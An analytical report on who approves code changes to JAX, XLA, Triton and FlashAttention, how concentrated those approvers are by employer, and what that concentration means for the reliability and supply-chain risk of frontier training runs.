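Meta's share of PyTorch approvals is a rough estimate, but the employers of JAX and Triton approvers are easier to identify. Google employees appear to make the final decision on every change to JAX, and all eight people on Triton's January 2025 list of core maintainers have given OpenAI as an affiliation. The approvers are harder to count, because much of JAX's approval process happens inside Google and Triton's governance text does not specify how many approvals a change needs.

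### How a public pull request gets into JAX

An outside contributor signs Google's contributor agreement and opens a pull request. GitHub runs the public tests and a JAX maintainer reviews the code. According to JAX's contributor guide, a maintainer then labels the pull request "pull ready", which starts a larger set of tests, including some on GPUs and TPUs that GitHub's standard test service does not offer. Outsiders cannot see the detailed results, so the maintainer tells the contributor about any failures. Some are minor, such as a numerical test that needs a different tolerance on a TPU than on a CPU.

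JAX's guide doesn't describe what happens next, but OpenXLA's *Copybara quirks* does so for XLA, the compiler that JAX uses and that the OpenXLA project develops. Google's internal repository holds the authoritative version of XLA's code, and a tool called Copybara copies changes in and out:

1. Copybara imports the pull request into the internal repository and reformats the code on the way.
2. Google runs additional tests.
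3. Google submits the change internally, with the original contributor as its author.
4. Copybara adds a matching commit to the public code and closes the pull request.

The public commit can differ slightly from the contributor's proposal, because Copybara may alter code in both directions.

JAX uses the same tool, since an account named copybara-service merges its changes on GitHub. Orbax is a Google library that saves the state of JAX models, and its guide, *How to Contribute*, also describes importing outside pull requests into Google's internal systems.

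JAX and XLA leave different records on GitHub. XLA closes an accepted pull request without marking it as merged, which would mislead a script in the same way as PyTorch's practice. JAX leaves an ordinary merge commit. In a run of eleven JAX commits from about June 2025, six came from an account named Google-ML-Automation. Two of the six merged a contributor's pull requests, and two updated the version of XLA. The other two changed JAX itself: one corrected a typo in an error message and the other shortened some printed output. Somebody presumably wrote those two changes, but the account name doesn't show who.

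### What outsiders can see of the approval

Changes that start inside Google leave even less of a public record. For example, in mid-2025 copybara-service opened and merged JAX pull request 30618, which changed how the project builds its installable packages. Before merging it, the account replaced the code twice and rewrote the title. The commit's listed author is Google-ML-Automation, the pull request has no assignee, and a public viewer shows "No reviews".

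Google's changes with no approval on GitHub were most likely reviewed in the company's internal system. JAX requires a human reviewer to "read, vet, and give final approval to the code" for all contributions, and OpenXLA requires review even for changes by project members. Someone using a script to look for approvals on GitHub would find none for these changes and might wrongly conclude that Google merges its own work without review.

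| | Pull request from outside Google | Change written inside Google |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Public | Sometimes hidden behind an automation account |
| Review discussion | Mostly public | Usually not public |
| Detailed GPU and TPU test results | Not public | Not public |
| Approval in Google's internal repository | Not public | Not public |

For XLA, outsiders can at least see on the pull request whether Google has imported a change and whether it passed the internal tests, according to OpenXLA's contributor guide. If the tests fail, a Google engineer is supposed to explain why in a comment, and contributors who hear nothing within a day should ask the reviewer.

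### How many people can approve changes to JAX?

JAX has no public counterpart to PyTorch's merge_rules file, and nobody appears to have published how many approvers it has. They probably all work for Google, because accepted changes have to go through a repository the company owns.

XLA's rules for its partners support this. OpenXLA has appointed "co-maintainers" at partner companies to check their colleagues' changes. Google responds faster to changes the co-maintainers have approved, but still does its own review. It aims to review half of these changes within three business days and 95% within six. It can still reject a change because it fails an internal test, or for technical, architectural or stylistic reasons. The co-maintainers are therefore reviewers but not approvers. If JAX works the same way, it has no outside approvers and an elephant factor of 1.

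An analyst could find a minimum number of Google approvers by listing the accounts that approved outside pull requests or labelled them "pull ready" over a year. The list would miss anyone who reviews only in Google's internal system. If bots opened 61% of JAX's pull requests, as the older record suggests, the list would cover approvals for at most 39% of the total.

Commit data doesn't show who approves changes to JAX. An Ecosyste.ms record from about 2024 lists 13,340 JAX commits by 663 authors. Its Development Distribution Score of 0.835 means the top author made 16.5% of the commits, or about 2,200. That author is unnamed in the record and could be an automation account that commits the work of dozens of engineers.

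JAX's rules on AI make each approval easier to interpret. The project does not permit agents that write code and submit pull requests on their own, and it requires a person to give the final approval. If Google follows this rule internally, a JAX approval means a human read the change. That may not always be true of PyTorch approvals if PyTorch adopts automatic approval for low-risk changes.

### Where JAX relies on XLA

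When a researcher compiles a JAX function, JAX records its operations and passes them to XLA, which combines them where it can before generating machine code. JAX's reviewers may therefore approve code that describes a calculation correctly but that XLA compiles incorrectly.

In early 2026, a user found that converting an array of true-or-false values to integers in JAX could give wrong numbers without crashing the program. Commenters traced the error to XLA and reported it there, according to Weekly Project News' *Weekly GitHub Report for Jax* (2026), and someone proposed a fix in JAX the same week.

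JAX also takes in XLA's changes in bulk. It pins an exact revision of XLA, and Google's automation account regularly updates the pin to a newer one. Whoever or whatever approves the update is relying on XLA's reviewers, much as PyTorch's approvers rely on Triton's when they update the Triton pin. XLA's changes are sometimes the only reason for a JAX release, as with version 0.9.0.1, a patch from 3 February 2026 that added four OpenXLA pull requests.

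A count of the people who can approve code used in a JAX training run has to include XLA's approvers as well as JAX's. The two groups may overlap, and counting both would not change the number of employers.

### Triton's maintainers and their powers

Triton's rules are more explicit than JAX's about who has authority. The documentation of Triton-Ascend, a version of Triton for Huawei's Ascend chips, includes a copy of Triton's *Governance Structure*. Under this structure, anyone can contribute. Module maintainers look after particular parts of the code, core maintainers look after the whole project, and a lead core maintainer decides when the others cannot agree.

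The copy lists eight core maintainers as of 30 January 2025, with Phil Tillet, who started the project, as lead. As a group, they can veto any decision by a module maintainer, under a sentence identical to one in PyTorch's governance document. They also decide what counts as a module and whether its development can stay in the main repository. The lead confirms and removes core maintainers, but the text has no procedure for choosing or replacing the lead.

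Only three modules in Triton's main repository had their own maintainers, according to a list dated 12 May 2024. Lei Zhang maintained the AMD backend, which generates code for AMD's GPUs. Keren Zhou, who is also a core maintainer, maintained the profiler and the interpreter, which runs kernels without a GPU. The core maintainers were responsible for everything else, including the backend for NVIDIA's GPUs. The Intel and CPU backends had two maintainers each, but their code was in separate repositories, where these rules do not apply.

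The core maintainers have wide discretion over outside contributions. They promise to accept bug fixes that meet their standards and include tests, but they can reject a performance improvement if they think it adds too much complexity. They treat any design change that doesn't fix a known problem as controversial, and they expect to accept few deep design changes from outsiders. They promise to explain their decisions and vetoes publicly.

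The names may have changed since January 2025. Triton's documentation had no governance page in its table of contents in October 2026. A record at Ecosyste.ms lists no separate governance file in the repository in August 2024, although parts of the governance text are dated three months earlier. The current version is most likely in CONTRIBUTING.md, where the project's README directs new contributors.

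### All eight core maintainers list OpenAI

Philippe Tillet joined OpenAI full time in 2020 to work on Triton, according to his author biography on NVIDIA's developer site. The site's biographies of three more core maintainers, Thomas Raoux, Peter Bell and Paweł Szczerbuk, also list OpenAI as their employer.

The evidence for the other four comes from *Linear Layouts* (Zhou, Lezcano-Casado and colleagues, 2025), a paper about Triton's compiler. Its eleven authors include all eight core maintainers, and every author lists OpenAI as an affiliation. Keren Zhou also lists George Mason University. The university's *NVIDIA-powered partnership accelerates AI at George Mason* (April 2026) described him as an assistant professor there and did not mention OpenAI.

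The table also lists each person's commits in a copy of Triton that OpenXLA keeps for its own use. Ecosyste.ms counts 3,379 commits by 371 people in that copy. The copy received no commits in the year to May 2026, so its history ends fairly close to the date of the maintainer list.

| Core maintainer, January 2025 | Affiliation | Commits |
|---|---|---|
| Phil Tillet (lead) | OpenAI | 693 |
| Keren Zhou | OpenAI and George Mason University | 369 |
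| Thomas Raoux | OpenAI | 243 |
| Zahi Moudallal | OpenAI | 98 |
| Peter Bell | OpenAI | 91 |
| Pawel Szczerbuk | OpenAI | 79 |
| Mario Lezcano-Casado | OpenAI | 55 |
| Jeff Niu | OpenAI | 43 |
| **Total** | | **1,671 (49%)** |

With all eight core maintainers counted under OpenAI, the elephant factor is 1. If Zhou were counted under the university instead, OpenAI's share would fall to seven in eight (88%), and the elephant factor would still be 1. Five of the eight would have to leave OpenAI before its share fell below half.

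OpenAI's share of commits is much smaller. The eight core maintainers made 49% of them. Justin Lebar, another author of the layouts paper, made 131 more, which brings the total to 53%. But some of these people contributed before they joined OpenAI. Bell, for example, previously worked at Quansight. OpenAI staff who are not in the table may also have made commits. The elephant factor by commits could therefore be 1 or 2, depending on how an analyst handles job changes.

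Triton also has far fewer main authors than PyTorch. Seven people made half of the commits in OpenXLA's copy, so the pony factor is 7, compared with at least 80 for PyTorch. The effective number is about 15. An earlier record of the main repository, from August 2024, has 2,415 commits by 330 people, and the top contributor made about 20% of them. Tillet's share in the later copy is similar, at 20.5%.

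### Who else might approve a Triton change

Triton may have more than eight approvers. Its governance text gives module maintainers authority over their own areas, and GitHub permissions may be broader than the text describes.

Two records from about 2024 give some idea of how much further. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / triton-lang / triton issue stats* and *GitHub / openai / triton issue stats*, which covers the repository under its former name, each list 15 accounts as maintainers. Nine accounts are on both lists, making 21 in total. Only four of these belong to core maintainers, and others belong to people who maintain the AMD, Intel and CPU backends.

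Adding the four missing core maintainers makes 25 people, at least ten of whom have listed OpenAI as an affiliation. If none of the other 15 worked there, OpenAI's share would be 40% and the elephant factor would be at least 2. But Ecosyste.ms probably takes these names from GitHub's labels for people with a formal role in a repository, and someone can have such a role without being able to merge anything. Both lists also seem to stop at 15 names, so they may leave people out.

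OpenAI's share of the people with authority is therefore 40% if one counts everyone with a formal role on GitHub, and 100% if one counts only those who can overrule the rest. The 100% figure is the better guide to who can block a change or set the project's direction, but the 40% figure may be closer to OpenAI's share of the people who could let a bad change in.

Each group's share of approving reviews should be easier to calculate for Triton than for PyTorch. GitHub marks 1,513 of the 1,970 pull requests in the older record as merged, so Triton evidently uses GitHub's usual merge process. A script could list the merged pull requests and collect their approving reviews directly from GitHub.

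### How Triton gets into runs whose authors never wrote it

A researcher can use Triton without knowing it. Suppose a PyTorch model adds two arrays, multiplies the result by a constant and sets negative values to zero. Normally, PyTorch runs three kernels and writes the intermediate results to the GPU's memory. The researcher can speed this up by calling torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler, on the model:

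1. TorchDynamo captures the three operations from the Python code.
2. TorchInductor combines them and writes a single Triton kernel.
3. Triton decides how to divide the numbers among the GPU's threads and memory, and translates the kernel into lower-level code.
4. Other compilers, including LLVM, turn that into instructions for the GPU.

The correctness of this kernel, which no person wrote or is likely to review, depends on code that PyTorch's and Triton's approvers accepted earlier.

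Step 3 has caused errors. Triton calls the arrangement of numbers across a GPU's hardware a layout. Developers used to have to write code for each kind of layout and for conversions between them. Zhou and colleagues found that 12% of the bugs filed in Triton's repository concerned layouts. They replaced the old system with one that represents each layout as a matrix of zeros and ones, so Triton can convert between layouts by matrix arithmetic. This fixed several bugs and made 265 benchmark cases 7% faster on average. It also changed how Triton compiles kernels for everyone who uses the new version, including people who only call torch.compile.

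Installing PyTorch also installs Triton and, according to Triton's README, replaces a developer's own copy of Triton with the public version. A frontier developer may still write its most important kernels in another language or not use PyTorch's compiler, so having Triton installed doesn't prove that a training run depends heavily on it.

More people are likely to use Triton indirectly as developers build tools on top of it. *Helion* (Ulgen, 2026) describes a language from Meta for writing kernels in PyTorch's style. Helion generates many Triton versions of a kernel and searches for a fast one. Its developers planned to support alternatives to Triton, which would eventually make Helion less dependent on Triton's maintainers.

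Google's software also uses Triton. OpenXLA keeps a copy because XLA uses Triton's language and compiler, so some JAX code on GPUs may be compiled with code that OpenAI employees approved. Google can choose when to take new versions. The copy has gone a year without commits, which suggests that Google either doesn't take every change or now gets them another way.

### The case for one employer

A single employer can pay a team to do work that volunteers would struggle to coordinate. For example, all eight of Triton's core maintainers and three colleagues took part in redesigning its layout system, a central part of the compiler. The new design also allows outside backends, such as Intel's, to define new layouts without changing Triton's core. A group spread across eight companies might have taken much longer to agree on it. NVIDIA credited its collaboration with OpenAI when Triton gained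 support for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in early 2025, and that work was probably easier to arrange with one team.

An employer can also add checks that a public project lacks. Google tests JAX changes on hardware that few volunteers own. It relies on JAX for its own models, so it has a strong reason to find errors before they spoil a training run.

Google's internal repository may also offer some protection against stolen accounts. An attacker who took over a JAX maintainer's GitHub account could approve a harmful change and label it "pull ready", but the change would still have to go through Google's systems. How much this helps depends on whether a Google employee has to approve the change again there, which JAX's guide does not specify. The internal repository would not protect against a dishonest employee, whose change could appear on GitHub with no public discussion.

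There is less evidence of such protection for Triton. Its maintainers merge changes on GitHub, and its governance text describes no further approval inside OpenAI. OpenAI may well test new versions before using them, but other users could already have the code by then.

### The case against

Google and OpenAI compete with many of the companies that have used this software, such as xAI (JAX) and Meta (Triton). Those users can change their own copies, but they need a competitor's approval to change the public version.

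OpenAI can delay the review of competitors' changes to Triton. Triton's maintainers "reserve the right to prioritize their own work over code reviews" and tell contributors not to expect a prompt review. Most open-source maintainers are busy and could reasonably say the same, but OpenAI can influence what counts as its employees' own work. If it asked all eight core maintainers to spend six months on kernels for its next model, a rival's improvements to the NVIDIA backend could go unreviewed without anyone breaking the rules.

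A rival may also have to disclose information to get a change accepted. OpenXLA asks for benchmark results and generally rejects optimisations that target specific models. This policy sensibly keeps the compiler useful to everyone, but a company with an unusual unreleased model would have to show that its change also helps others, or maintain the change privately.

AMD employs the maintainer of Triton's AMD backend, Zhang, who describes himself on his blog as a director of engineering in the company's AI group. But OpenAI's employees can overrule him or move the backend out of the main repository. Yue and Nagle studied this hold-up problem in the context of PyTorch's move to a foundation. Triton has not made the same move. On 1 December 2026, the PyTorch Foundation's project menu, shown above Simpson (2026), *TLX.ops*, included Helion but not Triton.

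OpenAI and Google have these powers, but that isn't evidence that either has misused them. AMD and Intel have kept working on Triton despite the risk. OpenAI and Google also have reasons to treat outsiders well, since outside engineers find bugs and add support for new hardware at no cost to them. If relations break down, Triton's licence lets anyone continue developing it from a copy. A rival that did so would also need people who understand the compiler, and many of them work for OpenAI.

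The case for a single employer is strongest on errors and stolen accounts, particularly at Google, where extra testing is documented. It is weak on priorities and funding, because internal tests don't help outsiders whose changes nobody has time to review, and one company's decision could remove every core maintainer at once.

An analyst could use public data to check whether Triton's maintainers favour their colleagues. They could group a year of Triton pull requests by the author's employer, then compare how long each group waited for a first review and what share the maintainers merged. The comparison would have to allow for the size and difficulty of the changes, since OpenAI's engineers know the code best and can discuss a change with the reviewer before submitting it. But if small bug fixes from AMD or Meta waited much longer than similar fixes from OpenAI, quality alone would be hard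 to accept as the explanation.

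## FlashAttention and other kernel libraries run by small teams

FlashAttention's code belongs to a university research group, and its contributors work for several companies. By contrast, Google appears to employ all of JAX's approvers, and OpenAI employs Triton's core maintainers. FlashAttention's rules for accepting changes are also less formal than those of PyTorch, JAX or Triton.

### What FlashAttention computes

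A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Attention compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens to score each pair. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Attention uses these weights to average the values.

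A text of 8,192 tokens produces a table of about 67 million scores, and a model computes many such tables in every layer. A simple program writes each table to the GPU's main memory and reads it back, which is slow. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory and never stores the whole table. But softmax needs the total over all the scores, as well as their maximum, which programs subtract first so that the powers of e don't become too large. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running maximum and total, and corrects its earlier results whenever a larger score appears.

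For example, suppose a token's scores for two tokens are 1 and 3, and those tokens' values are 10 and 20. After the first score, the maximum is 1, the running total is 1 and the weighted sum is 10. The second score raises the maximum to 3, so the program multiplies the earlier total and sum by e^(1−3), or about 0.135, before adding the new terms. The total becomes 1.135 and the sum 21.35. Dividing the sum by the total gives 18.8, the same answer as the full table.

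### Why each GPU generation needs new code

The method is simple enough for a textbook, but its speed depends on details of the chip.

| Version | Released | Main target | Reported speed | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | 2022 | A100 | 7.6 times standard PyTorch attention | 5, at universities |
| FlashAttention-2 | July 2023 | A100 | About 2 times the first version | Tri Dao |
| FlashAttention-3 | July 2024 | H100 | 1.5 to 2 times FlashAttention-2 | 6, at Colfax Research, Meta, NVIDIA, Princeton and Together AI |
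| FlashAttention-4 | March 2026 | B200 | Up to 1.3 times NVIDIA's cuDNN | 6, including staff of Princeton, Together AI, Meta and Colfax Research |

Dao rewrote FlashAttention from scratch for its second version, using NVIDIA's CUTLASS library, according to Stanford CRFM's *FlashAttention-2* (2023). *FlashAttention-3*, by Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, reports that the second version worked well on the A100 but reached only 35% of the theoretical speed of the next GPU, the H100. The third version raised this to 75%, but it came out more than a year and a half after NVIDIA began shipping H100s.

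FlashAttention-3 then could not run on the following generation, Blackwell, because NVIDIA had replaced the matrix instructions it used, according to PyTorch. For *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) had to redesign the kernel as well as translate it. For a typical block of the calculation on a B200, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 clock cycles. On an H100, by the same formulas, the multiplications would take 2,048 cycles and the exponentials 1,024. NVIDIA had doubled the speed of the units that multiply matrices but not of those that compute exponentials, so exponentials that used to fit easily into the time spent multiplying now took just as long.

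FlashAttention-4 gets round this in two ways. It calculates 10–25% of the exponentials on other parts of the chip, using a polynomial approximation. It also skips the correction for a new maximum unless the correction factor would exceed 256, and accounts for the skipped corrections at the end. The polynomial's largest error is about 600 times that of the built-in hardware, but Zadouri and colleagues found the two nearly indistinguishable after rounding to the 16-bit format used for the next step.

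Anyone who approves a change like this has to know the chip, the number format and the algorithm well enough to tell a harmless approximation from a harmful one. Few people do, and they can't just reuse the settings chosen for the last generation of chips. The newer B300 computes exponentials twice as fast, so its best settings will probably differ again.

### Who writes and approves FlashAttention

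Dao is an assistant professor at Princeton and a co-founder and chief scientist of Together AI, a company that sells computing for AI. The project's AUTHORS file lists only him, according to a copy in Hugging Face's *flash-attention*. Under the project's licence, which Microsoft reproduces in its notices for the small language model phi-2, the file shows who holds the copyright, so it is not a list of maintainers. In late 2025, a contributor added a separate AUTHORS file for FlashAttention-4.

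A 2024 record at Ecosyste.ms shows no code-owners, governance, security or contributing file for the repository. Dao AI Lab, the group that owns it, listed no public members on its GitHub page in November 2024. Outsiders therefore could not see a rule for accepting changes or the names of everyone who could accept them.

The August 2025 record in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Dao-AILab / flash-attention issue stats* has 140 pull requests from 104 authors and lists four accounts as maintainers. At least three belong to people who co-wrote FlashAttention papers: Jay Shah, Ted Zadouri and Ganesh Bikshandi. Dao leads the group but is missing, probably because the list includes only people who had opened a pull request. The four listed accounts had opened eight pull requests between them, and GitHub labelled exactly eight of the 140 as coming from people with a formal role in the project.

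More recent data show who proposes changes. NewReleases, a service that reposts software release notes, lists the 146 pull requests that the project merged between version 2.8.3, in August 2025, and the first test release of FlashAttention-4, in March 2026. They came from 47 accounts:

- Driss Guessous opened 50 (34%).
- Jay Shah opened 16 (11%).
- Reuben Stern opened 11 (8%).
- The other 44 people opened 69 (47%), and none of them opened more than eight.

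The pony factor is therefore 3 and the effective number about 7. Shah and Stern write for Colfax Research, a small company that specialises in GPU programming. Guessous led the work on FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature that Stern's *A User's Guide to FlexAttention in FlashAttention CuTe DSL* attributes to Meta's PyTorch team. If Guessous was at Meta throughout this period, Meta and Colfax account for 53% of the pull requests. The elephant factor is then 2, unless other Meta employees opened at least 23 of the remaining 69.

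Guessous was not among the four maintainers in August 2025, when he had opened only two of the recorded pull requests. By 2026 he was the listed author of the FlashAttention-4 package. The leading contributor can change again just as quickly. In three test releases from April to June 2026, an account called Johnsonms opened eight of the 23 pull requests and Guessous opened three, according to NewReleases' *github Dao-AILab/flash-attention fa4-v4.0.0.beta8* and the notes for beta 15 and beta 17. This small sample suggests that the project could find new contributors when it needed them.

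### Commits that skip the pull request

Dao opened none of the 146 pull requests, but he was still writing code. Morph's *flash-attention* contains a copy of the repository, probably from autumn 2025, whose latest commit is a change by Dao to the Blackwell kernels. The commit's title has no pull request number and does not appear in the release notes, so he almost certainly added the change to the main code directly.

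This seems to have been common in the project's earlier years. By August 2025, FlashAttention had about 1,800 issues and pull requests. The Ecosyste.ms record covers 795 of them, including 80 merged pull requests. If the rest are similar, the project had merged about 180 pull requests. Morph's copy has 1,120 commits. Some pull requests may have added several commits each, but they would have to average more than six to account for them all.

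Nobody appears to have published current commit shares for FlashAttention. Star History's *Dao-AILab/flash-attention* lists what appear to be 221 contributors in November 2026, but not how much each contributed. The table illustrates the effect of direct commits by adding 100 from one extra person to the 146 pull requests, counting each pull request as one change. It also includes a reviewer who approved 73 of the pull requests.

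| | Pull requests only | With 100 direct commits |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 146 | 246 |
| Pony factor | 3 | 2 |
| Effective number | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| Reviewer's share | 50% | 30% |

A count of approvals would also give a review share of zero to the person who made the direct commits, although they could change the code without asking anyone. A script should therefore start from the commits in the main code, as for PyTorch, and put those without a pull request in a separate group. The author is the only person known to have read the changes in that group. Somebody else may have reviewed them privately, particularly in a research group whose members work together every day, but the public history wouldn't include that.

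### How the code reaches a training run

The most direct route is to install the package. For FlashAttention-4, an automated job builds the package from the main code on a schedule, according to the publication details for Dao-AILab's *FlashAttention-4 (CuTeDSL)*. The release history in Guessous's *Flash Attention 4* (2026) lists a new test version every Wednesday from 17 June to 23 September 2026. Whoever accepts a change into the main code in effect approves its release, and a mistake can reach users within a week. The PyTorch 2.10 schedule, by contrast, gave testers seven weeks.

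The project had no automated tests of FlashAttention-4 on a B200 until about April 2026, a month after the first test releases. Before then, developers could run the tests by hand, but nothing forced them to.

The older package is released much less often. *flash-attn 2.8.3.post1* (Dao, 2026) lists no release between August 2025 and 11 June 2026. Users can also pin a version. For example, a modified copy of the training library GPT-NeoX pinned version 2.2.1 (Ecosyste.ms, *Package Usage*). Somebody at the AI developer then has to approve each update.

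FlashAttention also reaches users inside other libraries. PyTorch has included FlashAttention-2 since version 2.2, and xFormers, a Meta library of parts for language models, keeps a copy of Dao-AILab's code among its third-party files. A change must then be approved twice, first in Dao's repository and then by whoever updates the copy. The second approver mostly relies on the first, as PyTorch's approvers do when they update Triton.

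Copying code, like pinning a version, can delay fixes. Candle, a machine-learning framework for the Rust language, had an old copy of FlashAttention-2 that lacked several later corrections. Its developers' discussion on GitHub includes a comparison of the copy with version 2.8.3, in which a similarity of 1 means identical results. Similarity was 0.9997 for texts of up to 200 tokens but 0.70 for texts of 20,000 to 25,000 tokens. The test used a finished model, not a training run, but an outdated copy could cause similar errors in training without anyone having approved a bad change.

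PyTorch's FlexAttention, a newer option, lets researchers define their own variant of attention in a few lines of Python and can use FlashAttention-4 to run it. The final kernel then combines the researcher's formula, code that PyTorch's approvers accepted and code that FlashAttention's approvers accepted.

Finally, a company can write its own version. OpenAI's kernel team implemented the FlashAttention-2 algorithm in Triton and published it as Triton's *Fused Attention* tutorial. NVIDIA has attention kernels in cuDNN, and Google has its own for TPUs. A frontier developer may well have private kernels based on any of these. In that case, its own engineers approve the code, and FlashAttention's team influences the training run only through the published algorithm.

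### Other kernel libraries

The open libraries CUTLASS, xFormers, Transformer Engine and DeepGEMM are run in different ways. NVIDIA's Transformer Engine speeds up training by doing some of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. DeepGEMM, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, multiplies matrices in 8-bit formats.

| Library | Main employer | Indication of team size | How changes get in |
|---|---|---|---|
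| FlashAttention | None | 47 people opened the 146 pull requests, and three of them opened 53% | No written rule in 2024; some commits go in directly |
| CUTLASS | NVIDIA | About 20 people in its suggested citation | NVIDIA develops much of it internally and publishes whole releases at once |
| Transformer Engine | NVIDIA | No published figure | NVIDIA staff review pull requests on GitHub |
| xFormers | Meta | About 15 people in its suggested citation | Meta copies many commits from an internal repository |
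| DeepGEMM | DeepSeek | Four people in its 2025 citation | DeepSeek staff decide |

The team sizes are only rough guides, because a suggested citation credits the people who built a library, some of whom have left, and doesn't show who can approve changes today. Much of the review for CUTLASS and xFormers, as for JAX, isn't visible on GitHub. Review shares would be easiest to compute for Transformer Engine.

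The four company libraries probably all have an elephant factor of 1 for approvals. Each depends on its owner's budget, but the owner can assign replacements when someone leaves. No single company's decision would remove most of FlashAttention's contributors, but no company is responsible for replacing Dao either.

The teams in the table overlap. Vijay Thakkar was at NVIDIA when he co-wrote the FlashAttention-3 paper and at Meta by the time of FlashAttention-4. A member of the xFormers team helped speed up FlashAttention-2 for running trained models. Adding up the headcounts would therefore count some specialists twice, and one company could hire people away from several libraries at once.

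About ten of the 146 FlashAttention pull requests updated CUTLASS or its Python version, CuTe DSL, in which Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4. One of these updates was needed to avoid a crash. Each update brought in code that NVIDIA employees had accepted, so a count of FlashAttention's approvers has to include CUTLASS's approvers.

### Do short kernels and substitutes solve the problem?

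The risk of relying on these small teams can be overstated. A kernel does one well-defined job, so a newcomer can learn it without understanding all of PyTorch. Anyone can check its output against a slow but simple program, and several other kernels do the same job. Existing copies of FlashAttention would still work if all its maintainers left.

The basic FlashAttention algorithm is short enough to fit in one tutorial file, but the library is much larger. The compressed source archive for one July 2026 version of FlashAttention-4 was 353 kilobytes, which probably means more than a million characters of code and tests. Much of that handles different chips, text lengths and variants of attention. Coding agents have made such code quicker to write and port, but somebody still has to judge the result.

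Testing is a stronger argument. FlashAttention-2's tests run the kernel and a PyTorch baseline on the same inputs and require that the kernel's largest numerical error be at most twice the baseline's. Few parts of a training system have such a clear standard of correctness. A developer can run these tests without trusting the people who wrote the kernel or knowing who they are.

But a test covers only the cases somebody chose. Pull requests from August 2025 to March 2026 fixed two race conditions, in which the result depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Others fixed a program that read memory after releasing it, a kernel that hung on certain patterns of empty blocks, and an overflow, in which a number grew too large for its 32-bit format. Code with bugs like these can pass a comparison on ordinary inputs and fail only at unusual sizes or on some runs. An attacker could also try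 to keep a deliberate error within the test's tolerance.

The value of substitutes depends on how much slower they are. Zadouri and colleagues measured FlashAttention-4 as up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13 and up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version on the B200. If a 30-day training run spent 20% of its time, or six days, on attention with FlashAttention-4, switching to cuDNN would add at most 1.8 days and switching to the Triton version at most 10.2 days. The longer delay would be expensive, but neither would stop a frontier developer.

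The copies in PyTorch and xFormers aren't real substitutes for Dao's library, because they share code with it and may share its bugs. cuDNN and the Triton version have separate code, so they are also useful for checking FlashAttention's results. But switching to them means relying on NVIDIA's or OpenAI's approvers, and outsiders can't count cuDNN's approvers because NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code of its attention kernels.

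Substitute kernels also help more when people leave than when someone inserts a harmful change. A departure is obvious, and users have months to switch. If the change causes a silent error, users won't know to switch until they notice it, and by then the run may have trained for weeks on bad numbers.

Developers have the fewest attention kernels to choose from when a new generation of GPUs arrives. NVIDIA's cuDNN had fast kernels for Blackwell early, while FlashAttention-3 didn't run on it and its successor was still in development. A developer that wanted to train on the new chips straight away had to rely on NVIDIA, accept slower code or employ people who could write the kernels themselves.

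## Estimating how many people approve code for frontier training runs

A developer that trains a model with PyTorch, Triton and FlashAttention relies on the approvers of all three projects. Some of those people could approve a change but rarely do, and some projects have far fewer of them than others, so it takes three counts to describe the group:

- **Total approvers** are all the people who could approve a change in at least one project that the run uses. An attacker looking for an account to steal can choose from all of them.
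- **Main approvers** are the smallest groups that gave at least half of each project's approvals in the past year. Most of the code gets in on their judgment.
- The **stall number** is the fewest people whose loss would leave one needed project with nobody to approve changes. A project is needed if the developer has no good substitute for it.

### A worked example

Suppose a run needs three projects with 40, 8 and 3 approvers, and two people are approvers in two projects each. The three figures add up to 51, but that counts two people twice, so there are 49 approvers. The stall number is 3, because losing all three approvers in the smallest project would stop it.

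The main approvers are identified by the approvals they gave. If six people gave half of the approvals in the largest project, two in the next and one in the smallest, there are nine main approvers, or fewer if someone is in more than one group. Each project should be counted separately, because pooling the approvals would hide the smaller projects. If the projects merged 15,000, 1,500 and 150 changes, the largest would account for 90% of the pool, and the person who approves most of the smallest project's code would not be counted.

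Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance per year of compromising any one approver through theft, deception or pressure. This rate is only a placeholder. If the risks are independent, the chance that an attacker compromises at least one of the 49 in a given year is 1 − 0.999⁴⁹, or about 4.8%.

If every change needed two approvals, the attacker would have to compromise two people in the same project. Forty people form 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs, eight form 28 and three form 3, for a total of 811. The chance that both people in a pair are compromised is 0.001², or one in a million, so the total risk is about 0.08%, which is about 60 times lower than with one approval.

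That improvement depends heavily on approvers' accounts being compromised independently, which is less likely when they share an employer. Colleagues often use the same login system and type of laptop, and may report to the same manager. Suppose the 40 approvers in the largest project all work for one company, and an intruder has an additional 0.1% chance each year of taking control of all their accounts at once. This raises the overall risk from 4.8% to 4.9% if one approval is required, but more than doubles it, from 0.08% to 0.18%, if two are required. If the chance of such a breach were 1%, the risk would be 5.7% with one approval and 1.1% with two, so the second approval would cut the risk by a factor of only five.

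Shared risk can also lower the first figure. If all 49 people worked for one company and their accounts were either all compromised or all safe, with each person's chance of compromise still 0.1%, the overall risk would be 0.1% under either rule. That is much lower than 4.8%, because the attacker has one target instead of 49, but higher than 0.08%, because the second approver adds no protection.

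Employers also affect the stall number. Having two employers within a project helps because one can carry on if the other withdraws, but having a different employer for each project does not help. If three companies each run one needed project, and each has a 5% chance of disbanding its team in a given year, the chance that at least one project loses its team is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If one company ran all three, the chance would be 5%, but all three projects would lose their teams together.

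### People who work on more than one project

Adding PyTorch's 49 named approvers from 2022 to Triton's eight core maintainers from 2025 would count two people twice, Mario Lezcano and Peter Bell. PyTorch's *[GHF][BE] Move merge rules to yaml (#84065)* shows that both could approve PyTorch changes in 2022. Lezcano is now a maintainer of both projects, and PyTorch lists him as its only active maintainer for linear algebra. Bell has moved to Triton and has emeritus status at PyTorch.

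There may be more overlap in the build systems and compilers. In about 2024, Ecosyste.ms marked Nikita Shulga and Andrey Talman, who maintain PyTorch's build and testing system, as Triton maintainers. Its older Triton record also includes Jason Ansel, who maintains TorchDynamo. If their GitHub roles let them approve Triton changes, four people can approve changes in both projects.

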